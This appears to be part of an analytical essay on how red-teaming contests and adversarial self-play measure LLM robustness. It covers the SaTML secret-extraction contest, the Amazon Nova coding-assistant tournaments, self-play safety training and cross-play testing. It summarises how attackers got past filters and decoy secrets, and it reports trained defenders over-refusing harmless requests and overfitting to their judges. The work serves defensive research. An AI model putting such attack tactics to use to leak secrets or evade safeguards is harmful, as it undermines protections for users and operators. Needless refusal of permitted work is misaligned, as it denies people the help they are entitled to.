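*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest, held for a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, in which defenders went first and attackers responded. Each defence had to stop a chatbot, either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, from revealing a random six-character string in its instructions. Defenders could add further instructions, a program that edited the chatbot's answers, and a second language model that also edited them, with at most 512 characters of text or code for each.

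In the attack phase, teams could practise as much as they liked on each defence with random secrets. They then had ten guesses at a fixed secret, and every scored conversation they opened reduced the points they could earn. Attackers saw only the final answers, but the best teams worked out in detail how the defences functioned.

Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defences, of which the organisers accepted 44 after checking that the chatbot remained useful. Attackers held 137,063 conversations and got a secret out of every one of the 44 defences at least once. The success rate depends heavily on what one counts:

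| Unit counted | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,461 | 137,063 | 4% |
| Pairs of an attacking team and a defence it tried | 610 | 1,186 | 51% |
| Defences | 44 | 44 | 100% |

The 4% figure would badly mislead a developer because it includes practice conversations and thousands of near-copies of the same attack. The middle row is more informative, since it shows that a team that tried to break a given defence eventually succeeded about half the time.

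Attackers succeeded more often in longer conversations. Based on the published shares, they succeeded in about 3% of conversations in which they sent one message and about 11% of those in which they sent four to seven. This is probably partly because attackers kept going when a conversation looked promising and gave up otherwise.

The organisers treated usefulness as a pass/fail condition. They tested each defence on standard exam-style questions, held some conversations themselves, and rejected defences that were too restrictive. This condition extends the ceiling on false refusals described in the first section to other kinds of damage to the chatbot's answers. However, a defence just inside the limit scores the same as one that does no damage, so teams have an incentive to sacrifice as much usefulness as the limit allows.

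Among accepted defences, each started with a value of 1 and lost 15% of its current value whenever another team extracted its secret in the scored phase. After n teams, the value was

v = 0.85ⁿ.

A defence that five teams had broken was therefore worth 0.44, and one that six had broken was worth 0.38. Ranking defenders by this score gives the same order as counting the teams that broke each defence. A strict worst-case score could not have ranked them, because all 44 defences were broken and would have tied.

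The count measures how many of the participating attackers beat a defence. It is a reasonable measure of difficulty, but it depends on who entered and which defences they chose to try. On average, about 14 teams extracted a secret from each of the 44 defences, counting practice secrets. Debenedetti and colleagues name the three winning teams but don't say how many attackers broke each of their defences, so it is unclear how much harder the best defences were to break than the rest.

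The winners' methods suggest that the gap was a difference in effort rather than in kind. All three teams hid the real secret among fakes and filtered the answers, but attackers learned to recognise the fakes and get around the filters. Some defences behaved differently when an answer contained the real secret, which let attackers confirm the secret without using one of their ten guesses.

Six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following the defenders' instructions. One winning team suggested that GPT-3.5 was also better at following an attacker's instructions to disguise the secret, and that filters were therefore less likely to catch it.

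### Coding assistants in repeated tournaments

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between ten university teams. Five built automated attackers, and five protected a coding assistant based on a model Amazon made for the event. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, each of at most five messages and five replies. An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. A code-analysis tool looked for the flaws, and three human experts voted on the rest.

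The first tournament gave attackers too little information to adapt to particular defenders, so from the second tournament on, each attacker got 200 unscored practice conversations per opponent. The attacking programs could adjust themselves between practice and the scored round, but their builders could not change them.

The organisers multiplied each attacker's share of successful conversations by a diversity score to discourage attackers from repeating one trick. In the third tournament, one attacker succeeded in 19% of its conversations with a defender, but a diversity score of 60 out of 100 reduced this to 11.4%. The score was higher when the successful conversations shared less wording. An attacker could therefore raise it by rephrasing the same trick, so a high score doesn't show that the attacker found many different weaknesses.

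The defender's score was

average defence success × (usefulness / 100)⁴,

where usefulness is measured relative to the original, unprotected model and capped at 100. Two cases from the first tournament show how steep the penalty is. One defender stopped 87.1% of attacks with a usefulness of 74.66, and another stopped 75.1% with a usefulness of 91.91:

87.1 × 0.7466⁴ = 87.1 × 0.311 ≈ 27.1

75.1 × 0.9191⁴ = 75.1 × 0.714 ≈ 53.6

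A third defender stopped only 50.3% of attacks but lost no usefulness, so it scored 50.3 and easily beat the first. Near full usefulness, each 1% loss of usefulness lowers the score by about 4%. If a defender stops 80% of attacks and a change would lower its usefulness from 100 to 95, it would have to stop more than 98% after the change to raise its score. Like λ in the first section, the fourth power reflects a judgement about how much usefulness matters. Sahai and colleagues chose it after trying several ways to combine the two measures.

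This formula averages defence success over the five attackers, so it does not measure the worst case. The published results of the third tournament allow a comparison of the average with the worst case. All percentages in this table are shares of conversations.

| Official rank | Average defence success | Usefulness | Official score | Strongest attacker's success | Rank by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
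| 1 | 85.4% | 99.0 | 82.1 | 44.5% | 2 |
| 2 | 82.9% | 99.5 | 81.3 | 65.5% | 4 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 99.1 | 72.3 | 38.5% | 1 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 98.9 | 70.5 | 61.5% | 3 |
| 5 | 49.2% | 95.3 | 40.6 | 83.5% | 5 |

The same attacker was the strongest against all five defenders. It beat the second-ranked defender in two conversations out of three. That defender almost completely stopped three of the other attackers, which hid its weakness against the strongest one. With 200 conversations per pairing, the difference between 44.5% and 38.5% could be chance, but the difference between 44.5% and 65.5% is too large for that.

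The third-ranked defender also had 119 failed conversations, and the published totals add up only if these counted as wins for the attacker. If they had counted as successful defences, this defender would have come first on the official score too. An attacker gets neither flawed code nor help with a crime from a failed conversation, although unreliability does make the assistant a worse product.

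The scores only partly support Sahai and colleagues' conclusion that the defenders became consistently safer from one tournament to the next. The number of conversations in which a defender helped with a cyberattack fell from 587 out of 5,000 in the first tournament to 178 in the third, but the number with flawed code rose from 967 to 1,039. Average defence success across the five defenders was 68.8% in the first tournament, 67.3% in the second and 73.2% in the third. Because the attackers were improving as well, these figures don't show how much either side improved. To find out, the organisers would have had to run the first tournament's attackers against the later defenders, and new attackers against the early ones.

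The two kinds of success also measure different skills. A defender can refuse to help with a cyberattack, but when a user makes an ordinary request for code, it has to write a secure program. Defenders also knew which tool would look for flaws, and at least one team used that tool in training, so some of the measured security may be skill at satisfying the tool. The experts' labels, by contrast, were strict on defenders. If a request was clearly malicious, the experts counted any code in the reply as a successful attack, even if the code was harmless.

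Four attack teams and four defence teams reached the final, where eight experts made their own attacks on the assistants, reviewed a sample of the automated attacks and then chose the winners by discussion. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* names the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as the winning defender and Purdue University as the winning attacker. The choice of winners reflects the judges' opinions as well as the tournament scores, so it cannot be derived from the formula alone.

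### The 2026 edition

For 2026, Amazon changed the task to building web applications and split each tournament into two phases. In the first, coding assistants add features to an application while talking to simulated users. The attacking teams build the harmless users, and the defending teams build malicious ones to send against their rivals. In the second phase, the attacking teams' agents search the finished applications for weaknesses.

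This design responds to a problem in the first year, when Amazon struggled to produce new usefulness tests as quickly as the attacks evolved. Sahai and colleagues suggested giving that job to the attackers. The 2026 rules discourage attackers from writing impossible tasks to make the defenders look useless, by basing the attackers' rank partly on how well the assistants complete the tasks. A defender's rank combines usefulness and resistance to attack, but the rules give no formula.

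Amazon's *Call for Proposals* offered each team $250,000 in funding and the winners a further $700,000 in prizes. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six tournament rounds from March to August, a final in September and an announcement of the winners in October. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### Contests with attackers only

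Many recent contests have no defending teams. In the agent challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan, members of the public competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a participant who got an assistant to open and disclose another patient's medical records. Nasr and colleagues ran the same type of contest for their study of twelve defences.

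In a contest with a fixed defence d, the attack teams search for the maximum of L(d, a) over attacks a. This suits a developer who wants to know how a finished product fails. The organisers don't need an elaborate formula for usefulness, because the companies that built the models already had commercial reasons to keep them useful. But if the organisers rank the models by failure rate, a model that refuses too much gains an unearned advantage.

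An attack-only contest cannot show whether a better defence was available. If attackers beat every model, it may be because nobody knows how to stop the attacks or because companies had not yet tried. In the SaTML contest, 39 teams tried to protect one short string and all failed. This is stronger evidence that the problem is hard, at least with the tools those teams could use.

The Gray Swan platform also adds successful attacks to public benchmarks. Developers who did not take part can then use these attacks, but the attacks were found by adaptive search against earlier models and are a static test for every later one.

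### How the rules change the meaning of a score

The main contests gave attackers very different opportunities.

| Contest | What attackers could learn about a defence | Main limits on attackers | How a defence won |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2017 | Nothing | Small pixel changes, 5 seconds per image | Highest average accuracy |
| Brown and colleagues' proposal | Everything | Clear images only, 10 a day per team | No confident mistake for 90 days |
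| SaTML 2024 | Its answers, with unlimited practice | 10 guesses, with a penalty for each scored conversation | Fewest successful teams |
| Amazon Nova 2025 | Its answers, with 200 practice conversations | English or readable code, 5 messages | Average success adjusted for usefulness, then judges |

Time limits exclude slow attacks from the set 𝒜. At NeurIPS 2017, a program had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images, and when scoring the defences, the organisers ignored any attack that failed to finish a batch. Four of the five best attacks at causing any error typically took between 421 and 497 seconds per batch. They evidently used nearly all the time available, so a longer limit would probably have lowered the defences' scores. In the Amazon contest, attackers had 45 seconds per message, which ruled out most long searches during a conversation.

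When a contest hides details of a defence or model from attackers, its scores apply only while those details stay secret. The NeurIPS 2017 winner cleaned each image with a neural network before classifying it. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences of this type can work against attackers who know nothing about them but have failed against attackers who know how they work. The Amazon organisers kept the underlying model private and shuffled the teams' identities before each tournament. That was a sensible way to encourage attacks that work on many systems, but the scores don't cover an attacker who obtains a copy of the model.

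Banning certain inputs, such as languages other than English, makes a defence look stronger than it would be in a product that accepts those inputs. Restrictions on defenders have the opposite effect, so the best defence in a contest may be far from the best one possible. According to AIcrowd, the 2018 image contest required every classifier to give the same answer each time and to consider each image separately. These rules made attacks easier to compare, but they excluded defences that use randomness or detect a suspicious series of queries. Defenders in the SaTML contest could not retrain the chatbot.

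Prizes determine how hard people try and what they work on. Under Brown and colleagues' rules, breaking a defence would have earned only a small payment, so if a defence had gone unbroken for 90 days, this would have meant only that nobody found a mistake for that amount. A criminal who stood to gain more would search for longer. The rules partly allowed for this by letting a team offer its own money as a reward for breaking its defence, and the team would get the money back if nobody succeeded.

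The scoring formula also affects where attackers spend their effort. In the Amazon contest, an attacker gained as much from ten extra successes against the weakest defender as from ten against the strongest, so the strongest may not have faced the most determined attacks. In the SaTML contest, breaking a defence that nobody else had broken earned an attacker about five times as many points as breaking one that ten teams had broken. This gave skilled teams a reason to focus on the hardest targets, as a worst-case measurement requires.

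Repeated rounds can give teams a reason to hold back their best methods. Amazon's defenders trained on the attacks that had beaten them, so if an attacker used its best method early, the defenders might learn to resist it before the final. Sahai and colleagues thought this partly explained why rankings changed so much between tournaments, and suggested running the contest continuously and averaging the results. Brown and colleagues planned to pay for each broken defence in the week it was first broken, splitting the money among the teams that broke it that week, so an attacker who waited would have risked losing the prize to another team.

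## Can models trained against each other provide the measurement?

Contests between teams are expensive, and most end after a few rounds. A developer could instead have AI models play both sides thousands of times and train them on the results. This produces a better-protected model, and the share of attacks that still succeed at the end of training would be a cheap measure of robustness if the attacker were as strong as a real one. But the attacker has practised mostly against one opponent and may have stopped succeeding for reasons that have little to do with the defence.

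### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself. Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimax problem for image classifiers:

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as altering each pixel slightly. The loss is high when the classifier is wrong. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches S for a change to each image that raises the loss, usually by following the gradient. The outer step adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The classifier always learns from attacks on its latest version.

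The result supports a claim of robustness only against the kinds of attack that the inner step searched for. Changes outside S never appear in training, so there is no particular reason to expect the classifier to resist them. The search may also miss the worst change inside S, and the classifier may then have learned to resist the changes the search finds but not the worst one. A tester therefore needs a stronger search than the one used in training.

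For language models, the inner search can be extremely slow. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, note that some earlier methods took hours to find a single attack. Newer systems train a language model to write attacks directly. If a(s) is the attack that this model writes for request s, then

max over attacker models of E[L(d, a(s))] ≤ E[max over a of L(d, a)].

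On the right, the attacker finds the best attack for each request separately, while on the left it has to use one learned way of writing attacks for every request. A trained attacker is therefore a faster but weaker substitute for a complete search.

### Four ways to set up the game

Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, uses one language model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a seed request to get past its own safeguards, then answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses on these outcomes. Half of the 26,000 seed requests are harmless, and the attacker also scores if the defender refuses one of them, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

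Liu and colleagues prove that if such a game reaches an equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible request, as scored by the judge. The proof assumes that a refusal scores zero. If some request led to a negative average score, the attacker would send it and the defender could do better by refusing, so the players would not be in equilibrium. The proof does not show that training ever reaches an equilibrium, and a defender that refuses everything would also satisfy the conclusion.

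Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, disagree with two of these design choices. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is itself unsafe, so their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time. They also reject directly opposed payoffs, because the attacker could then win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame rewards the attacker on harmful requests when the defender complies, and on harmless ones when the defender avoids answering. The judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, since language models are better at comparisons. It sees only the original request, which gives the attacker fewer ways to fool it.

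*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models but trains them in turns, updating one for 15 steps while the other stays fixed. Ordinary models often refused to write attacks, so the team first taught the attacker 20 known ways of rewriting a request. The game is explicitly sequential, and at its equilibrium the defender gives a best response to each request, so every answer it might give is safe. Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety only on average over the possible answers to a request. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing this equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, and their training only approximates it.

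*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repairs a system without retraining any model. An attacking agent looks for jailbreaks that get past a filter made of written rules. Another model adds more general rules based on the successful jailbreaks and checks that the filter still allows harmless requests. The attacking agent then tries again. In a second experiment, agents attack and repair the code of a web application for pharmacies.

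### How the trained defenders did against other attackers

The first three teams tested their final defenders against attackers not used in training. One was PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request after seeing the target's answers. The table compares PAIR with a fixed collection of jailbreaks by the share of harmful requests on which each succeeded. All results are for versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024.

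| Attack | Tested by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Newer defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks | Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | – |
| Fixed jailbreaks | Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% (AdvGame) |
| Fixed jailbreaks | Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% (MAGIC) |
| PAIR | Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | – |
| PAIR | Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% (AdvGame) |
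| PAIR | Wen and colleagues | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% (MAGIC) |

All three defences helped against PAIR, an attacker they had not trained with, but the improvement usually looked larger when measured with fixed jailbreaks. MAGIC reduced the success of the fixed jailbreaks by 72% and that of PAIR by 43%. In Paulus and colleagues' tests, Self-RedTeam reduced them by 41% and 17% respectively. AdvGame's two reductions were close, at 88% and 84%.

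The table cannot be used to rank AdvGame against MAGIC, because neither team tested the other's defender. Even the two teams that tested the same version of Self-RedTeam, the one its developers had published, got different results.

Stronger attacks succeeded much more often. Wen and colleagues report that MAGIC cut the success rate of one fixed set of jailbreaks from 36.5% to 2.3%. But an attacker that could hold a conversation and try ten strategies per goal still achieved 85.4% of its goals, down from 94.9% against the original model. AdvGame was weaker against a gradient search that produces unreadable text. The search succeeded on 25.3% of requests. Paulus and colleagues had trained AdvGame only on readable attacks and argue that a separate filter should catch unreadable ones.

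The choice of judge also affects how safe a trained defender looks. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, both to reward MAGIC in training and to score most of the fixed tests. For MAGIC's defender, Qwen3Guard flagged harmful answers to 1.9% of 320 plainly worded harmful requests, while OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged them for 13.4%. For the original model, the two rates were nearly equal, at 25.0% and 25.6%.

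A defender that had learned to satisfy its judge would produce this pattern. But Self-RedTeam was trained with a different judge and showed a similar gap, 4.7% compared with 19.4%, so the judges may also disagree about the borderline answers that trained defenders tend to give. In tests on small models, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found that attack success rates can depend more on the judge than on the attack. The defenders' improvements remained under independent judges, but their size is uncertain.

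Some of the improvement also came from refusing more. On Llama 3.1, another small open model, the AdvGame variant with the lowest attack success rate for each of the four adaptive attackers refused 54% of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. The original model refused about 1% of these requests, and the main AdvGame variant refused 30%.

Researchers disagree about how much the defender benefits from training the attacker too. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training a defender on fixed attacks. On a larger Qwen model, fixed jailbreaks from outside the training set succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after fixed-attack training. Paulus and colleagues also found that their defender was less safe if the attacker stayed fixed. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, however, the defender trained against a fixed attacker let through fewer jailbreaks (12.7%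 instead of 19.8%) but refused more ordinary harmless requests (18.8% instead of 5.5%). A fair test would compare the methods at the same false refusal rate.

Huang and colleagues' filter stopped none of the attacker's goals in the early rounds but 45% by the fourth. The average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.1. This increase is useful if an account gets only a few attempts, but an attacker with the full budget still achieved 55% of the goals. Each round tested the filter from the previous round, so no round tested the final filter, which includes the fourth set of repairs. It was tested on fixed prompts from four other collections. In one of these, it stopped 99% of the prompts, but the original filter had already stopped 96%.

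The agents repaired nine of ten vulnerabilities in the pharmacy application without breaking it. A comparison system had no attacker to report exactly what was wrong. In up to 60% of test cases, its repairs stopped the attack by disabling part of the application.

### Why a falling success rate is ambiguous

During Self-RedTeam's training, the attacker's success rate fell as the defender improved. The rate could also have fallen because the attacker became less capable, settled on a few familiar tricks, or forgot attacks that would still work.

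An attacker's tactics can narrow during training. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, one tactic made up 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%. OpenAI had seen similar narrowing in attackers trained against a single defender. If a defender learns to stop the most common tactic, the attacker's success rate may fall sharply even though the defender is still vulnerable to other tactics.

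The defender's training record can be equally misleading. Liu and colleagues trained one defender only on fixed attacks, to compare it with a self-play version. It quickly became almost perfect on those attacks, and during training it refused harmful requests more reliably than the self-play version. But it then did worse than the self-play version on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The attacker and defender may also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the defender learns to recognise role-play, so the attacker switches to translation. If the defender then trains mostly on translations, it may forget role-play, and the attacker can return to it. When the models train in turns, the attacker's success rate measured just after the defender's turn could be low every time, even if neither side makes lasting progress.

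In an idealised game, the attacker and defender would have no reason to cycle. The defender sees each request before answering, so its best answer does not depend on what else the attacker sends. Paulus and colleagues use this to show that an idealised version of AdvGame has a unique equilibrium. But a real model cannot learn its response to each request separately, because changing one response also affects others. It also trains only on the requests the attacker currently sends.

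A cross-play test can help distinguish between these explanations. The tester saves the attacker and defender after each round, then runs every saved attacker against every saved defender. The invented example below gives the share of attack goals achieved.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| Attacker 2 | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Attacker 3 | 35% | 30% | 10% |
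| Highest rate | 50% | 30% | 55% |

The training record would show only the diagonal, where the success rate falls from 30% to 20% to 10%. But attacker 1 achieves 55% of its goals against defender 3, so the latest defender has lost some of its ability to stop an old attack. Attacker 3 does worse than attacker 2 against defender 1, which suggests that the attacker has also lost some ability. The developer should choose defender 2 because the highest rate in its column is lower than in the others, although defender 3 has the lowest rate in the training record.

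The success rate would fall from left to right in every row if the defender were making lasting progress, and rise from top to bottom in every column if the attacker were improving as well. Confirming a cycle would take more rounds, because the tester would need to see old attacks return and work again after the defender had learned to stop them. Cross-play cannot reveal a weakness that no saved attacker exploits, so testers should also check which tactics the attackers use and how often they succeed against an unprotected model.

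Wen and colleagues ran a cross-play test with attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training. They report that the attacker improved early on, the defender adapted quickly, and the game gradually settled into an equilibrium. The test supports the first two claims better than the third. In an equilibrium, no attacker could do better against the final defender than the final attacker does, and the test cannot establish this because it included only attackers saved during training.

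An experiment by Wen and colleagues helps explain why the attacker's success fell. They gave MAGIC's final attacker and an untrained model one attempt at each of 600 harmful requests. Against the original Qwen model, the trained attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time and the untrained one 37.3%. The trained attacker also did better against three other models, so training had clearly made it more capable. Yet against MAGIC's own defender, it succeeded only 9.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the untrained model. The difference of nine requests could easily be chance, but the trained attacker had lost its advantage against the defender it trained with. Its low success rate was therefore partly due to the defender's training against its particular style of attack.

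Huang and colleagues ran part of a cross-play test by sending earlier jailbreaks to later filters. The later filters stopped more of them, which is evidence against forgetting. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark, crosses different models instead of training rounds, pairing three attackers with three defenders. This helps show whether a defender's result depends on a particular opponent.

### Training a fresh attacker against a frozen defender

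A stronger test is to freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it. Because the defender no longer changes, the new attacker can specialise in its weaknesses. In the Go experiments, a separately trained attacker usually beat the alternately trained defender when the defender used little search.

The fresh attacker approximates a best response, so its success rate is a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss. To estimate exploitability, the tester also needs the game's equilibrium value, which is usually unknown. A tester can try to bracket the value by also freezing the old attacker and training a new defender against it. If d₀ and a₀ are the frozen players and V is the equilibrium value, then in a game with directly opposed payoffs

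min over d of L(d, a₀) ≤ V ≤ max over a of L(d₀, a).

Suppose a newly trained attacker achieves 60% of its goals against the frozen defender, while a newly trained defender limits the frozen attacker to 5%. If both were true best responses, the game's value would lie between 5% and 60%, so the frozen defender's exploitability would be at most 55 percentage points. The loss also has to include false refusals.

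Because training is imperfect, the new attacker's success rate will tend to be too low and the new defender's loss too high. Both errors make the bracket look narrower than it is. A wide bracket is therefore strong evidence that the original players had not reached an equilibrium, but a narrow one may only mean that the new players trained badly. The bracket also does not apply directly to AdvGame, because its attacker and defender do not have opposite payoffs.

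To make a low success rate more convincing, the tester should train the same attacker against the unprotected model. If the attacker fails there too, the training method is at fault. The tester also needs several training runs, preferably from different starting models and tactics, and should continue each one until more training no longer helps the attacker. The final scoring should use a judge that neither side trained with.

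None of the four teams reports this test among its main results. PAIR and similar methods adapt to the frozen defender, but their searches can be short. Wen and colleagues gave PAIR only three rounds. Their gradient attack tried 6,400 candidates per request (50 steps of 128), compared with 256,000 in the well-known attack described earlier. Their results are good evidence that MAGIC resists brief searches better than the original model, but they don't show how it would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

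### How long would discovery and repair have to continue?

If testers keep finding attacks and developers keep fixing them, the system might eventually have no weaknesses left. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this would happen. They assume a fixed list of N possible attacks. In every round, the tester finds each unfixed attack with probability at least ε, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Before the next round, the developer permanently fixes every attack the tester found.

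A particular attack can survive one round with probability at most 1 − ε. After t rounds, the probability that it is still unrepaired is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The probability that at least one of N attacks remains cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so

P(any attack remains after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

The attacks need not be independent of each other. For example, let N = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, and suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure that nothing remains. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), it is enough to have

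t ≥ ln(1,000 / 0.05) / 0.05 ≈ 198.1,

or 199 rounds. (Using the original bound without this simplification gives 194.) After 100 rounds, an average of at most six attacks would remain, but a worst-case attacker needs only one of them.

The value of ε is demanding because, if all 1,000 attacks initially work, the tester has to find an average of at least 50 in the first round. A tester who tries one randomly chosen attack per round has an ε of only 0.001, and the same calculation gives about 9,900 rounds. If the tester never tries a certain kind of attack, ε is zero for that kind and the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker that uses one tactic 86.3% of the time could easily miss some kinds entirely, so running more rounds with it may not help.

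Imperfect repairs are less of a problem if the failed ones leave earlier protections intact. In that case, if only half of the repairs work, the effective ε falls to 0.025 and the number of rounds roughly doubles to 397.

It is much more serious if old weaknesses return. Suppose each repaired attack has a 0.1% chance of working again after each round. If u is the share of attacks that currently work, the number reopening balances the number repaired when

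0.05u = 0.001(1 − u).

This gives u ≈ 2%, so about 20 of the 1,000 attacks would work at any time, however long testing continued. Such losses are a realistic concern, because in the combinations of defences discussed above, training for one kind of protection often weakened another. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping every confirmed attack and a set of harmless requests, and checking after each update that the system blocks the attacks and allows the requests. This would catch the return of a known attack, though not necessarily a reworded version.

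The assumption of a finite list also offers limited reassurance. A chatbot with a limit on message length has finitely many possible inputs, but a tester cannot find 5% of the working attacks in each round if there are astronomically many of them. The theory becomes more practical when one repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose a tester draws one of 1,000 attacks at random in each round. Repairing them one at a time would take about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form 50 equal families and each repair covers a whole family, the average falls to about 225. A fresh attacker is a good way to test whether a repair generalises like this.

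For a list that keeps growing, for instance because the system accepts longer conversations or gains new tools, Majumdar and Chavan prove the weaker result that, under similar assumptions, the developer eventually repairs each particular attack. There may always be another that still works. For example, if the list is endless and the developer repairs one attack per day, the hundredth attack stops working on day 100, but an attacker who knows the rest of the list can succeed on any day. The worst-case success rate would therefore stay at 100% forever.

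A developer may still be able to make attacks unprofitable without repairing them all. In the paper's Stackelberg game, the defender first chooses m, the rate at which it finds a weakness before the attacker does, and μ, the rate at which it ends a successful attack. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend searching. If v is the attacker's gain per unit of time, r is how quickly each unit of effort finds the weakness, and c is the cost of that effort, the attacker gives up when

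m · μ ≥ v · r / c.

With v = 4 and the other values all equal to 1, the attacker searches and succeeds half the time. Doubling both m and μ would make searching unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan chose these values for illustration, not from attack data. The result applies only to attackers who stop when the expected gain no longer covers the cost.

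## What can a game result establish about a deployed system?

After attacking a system, a tester can claim that a successful attack exists, that nobody found one with a stated amount of effort, or that none exists within a stated set 𝒜. Let L(d, a) be 1 if attack a beats defence d and 0 if it fails. A successful attack exists if L(d, a) = 1 for at least one a in 𝒜. The third claim is a guarantee, and it requires L(d, a) = 0 for every a in 𝒜. A failed search establishes this only for the attacks that somebody tried.

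### Showing that an attack exists

One working attack is enough to show that a deployed system's safeguards can fail, provided that it works again on the same version of the system and that the output is harmful. In June 2026, there was a dispute over whether an attack met the second condition. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing security concerns, and Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide about two weeks later. The Decoder links the ban to a jailbreak that Amazon had reported. Anthropic (2026) did not deny that the technique got past the safeguards, but said that it gave access only to routine defensive security work, which the safeguards block out of caution.

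Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply are compatible. A bypass existed, but it does not by itself show that an attacker gained anything dangerous. To show that, a tester would have to compare the answers obtained through the bypass with what the attacker could get from a weaker model or an ordinary search.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This figure measures performance against one fixed technique, so it is weak evidence that the classifier would block variations of that technique.

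### Proving that no attack exists within a stated set

Proofs of robustness for large image classifiers often come from randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image that Lucas and colleagues tested. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved, for Gaussian noise, how much an attacker can alter the image without changing the result of the vote.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If the attacker moves the image by a distance r, the probability of that answer is still at least

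Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The noisy copies of the original and of the altered image form two overlapping clouds. An answer that covers most of the first cloud must therefore cover part of the second, and the overlap limits how much it can lose. The answer keeps its majority while this expression is above 1/2, which holds for every r below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier returns "stop sign" for 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies. We can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28, the certified radius R is about 0.64. No change smaller than that can alter the majority answer, regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge of the system.

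A distance of 0.64 is small, though. Changing one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum is a distance of 1. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.64 is less than half a step per colour value on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker knocking over the stop sign, and it doesn't establish that the original answer was right. More noise would enlarge the radius for a given p, but it also makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the original method certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

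A small finite game can be solved exactly, which also gives a proof. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) solves one set in a computer network with five machines, one of which the attacker already controls. The players take turns. The attacker can spread to a connected machine or, at most twice in the game, destroy one it controls. The defender can inspect, isolate or repair machines. It must keep at least three machines running and never let the database and its backup be compromised or destroyed at the same time.

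Each machine has five possible conditions. Combined with whose turn it is and a record of each side's rules, this gives 5⁵ × 2 × 6 × 4 = 150,000 positions. The computer first marks as lost the 100,000 positions that already break the defender's rules. It then marks as lost every position where the attacker has at least one permitted move to a lost position, and every position where all of the defender's moves lead to one. It repeats this step until no new positions are marked.

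In this game, four rounds added 26,270 positions to the lost set and left 23,730 from which the defender can stay safe forever. The starting position was one of the safe positions, so a safe defence exists against every attacker the rules permit. If it had been in the lost set, that would have proved that no safe defence exists, because one side must have a winning strategy in such a game.

This proof applies to the model of the network. It assumes that the defender follows a safe strategy and that both players can see the whole position. The safe strategy can therefore depend on which machines are in one of the five conditions, "compromised, defender unaware", but a real defender wouldn't know which machines those are.

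Defenders can also perform very differently in systems with the same guarantee of safety. Hsain and Almuhammadi proved that a safe defence exists for two variants of the network, one with 13 links between machines and the other with five. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other, allowing only moves that kept the game safe. The defender kept an average of 22.7% of machines clean in the first network and 80.7% in the second. Unlike the guarantees, these averages are estimates, each based on ten training runs.

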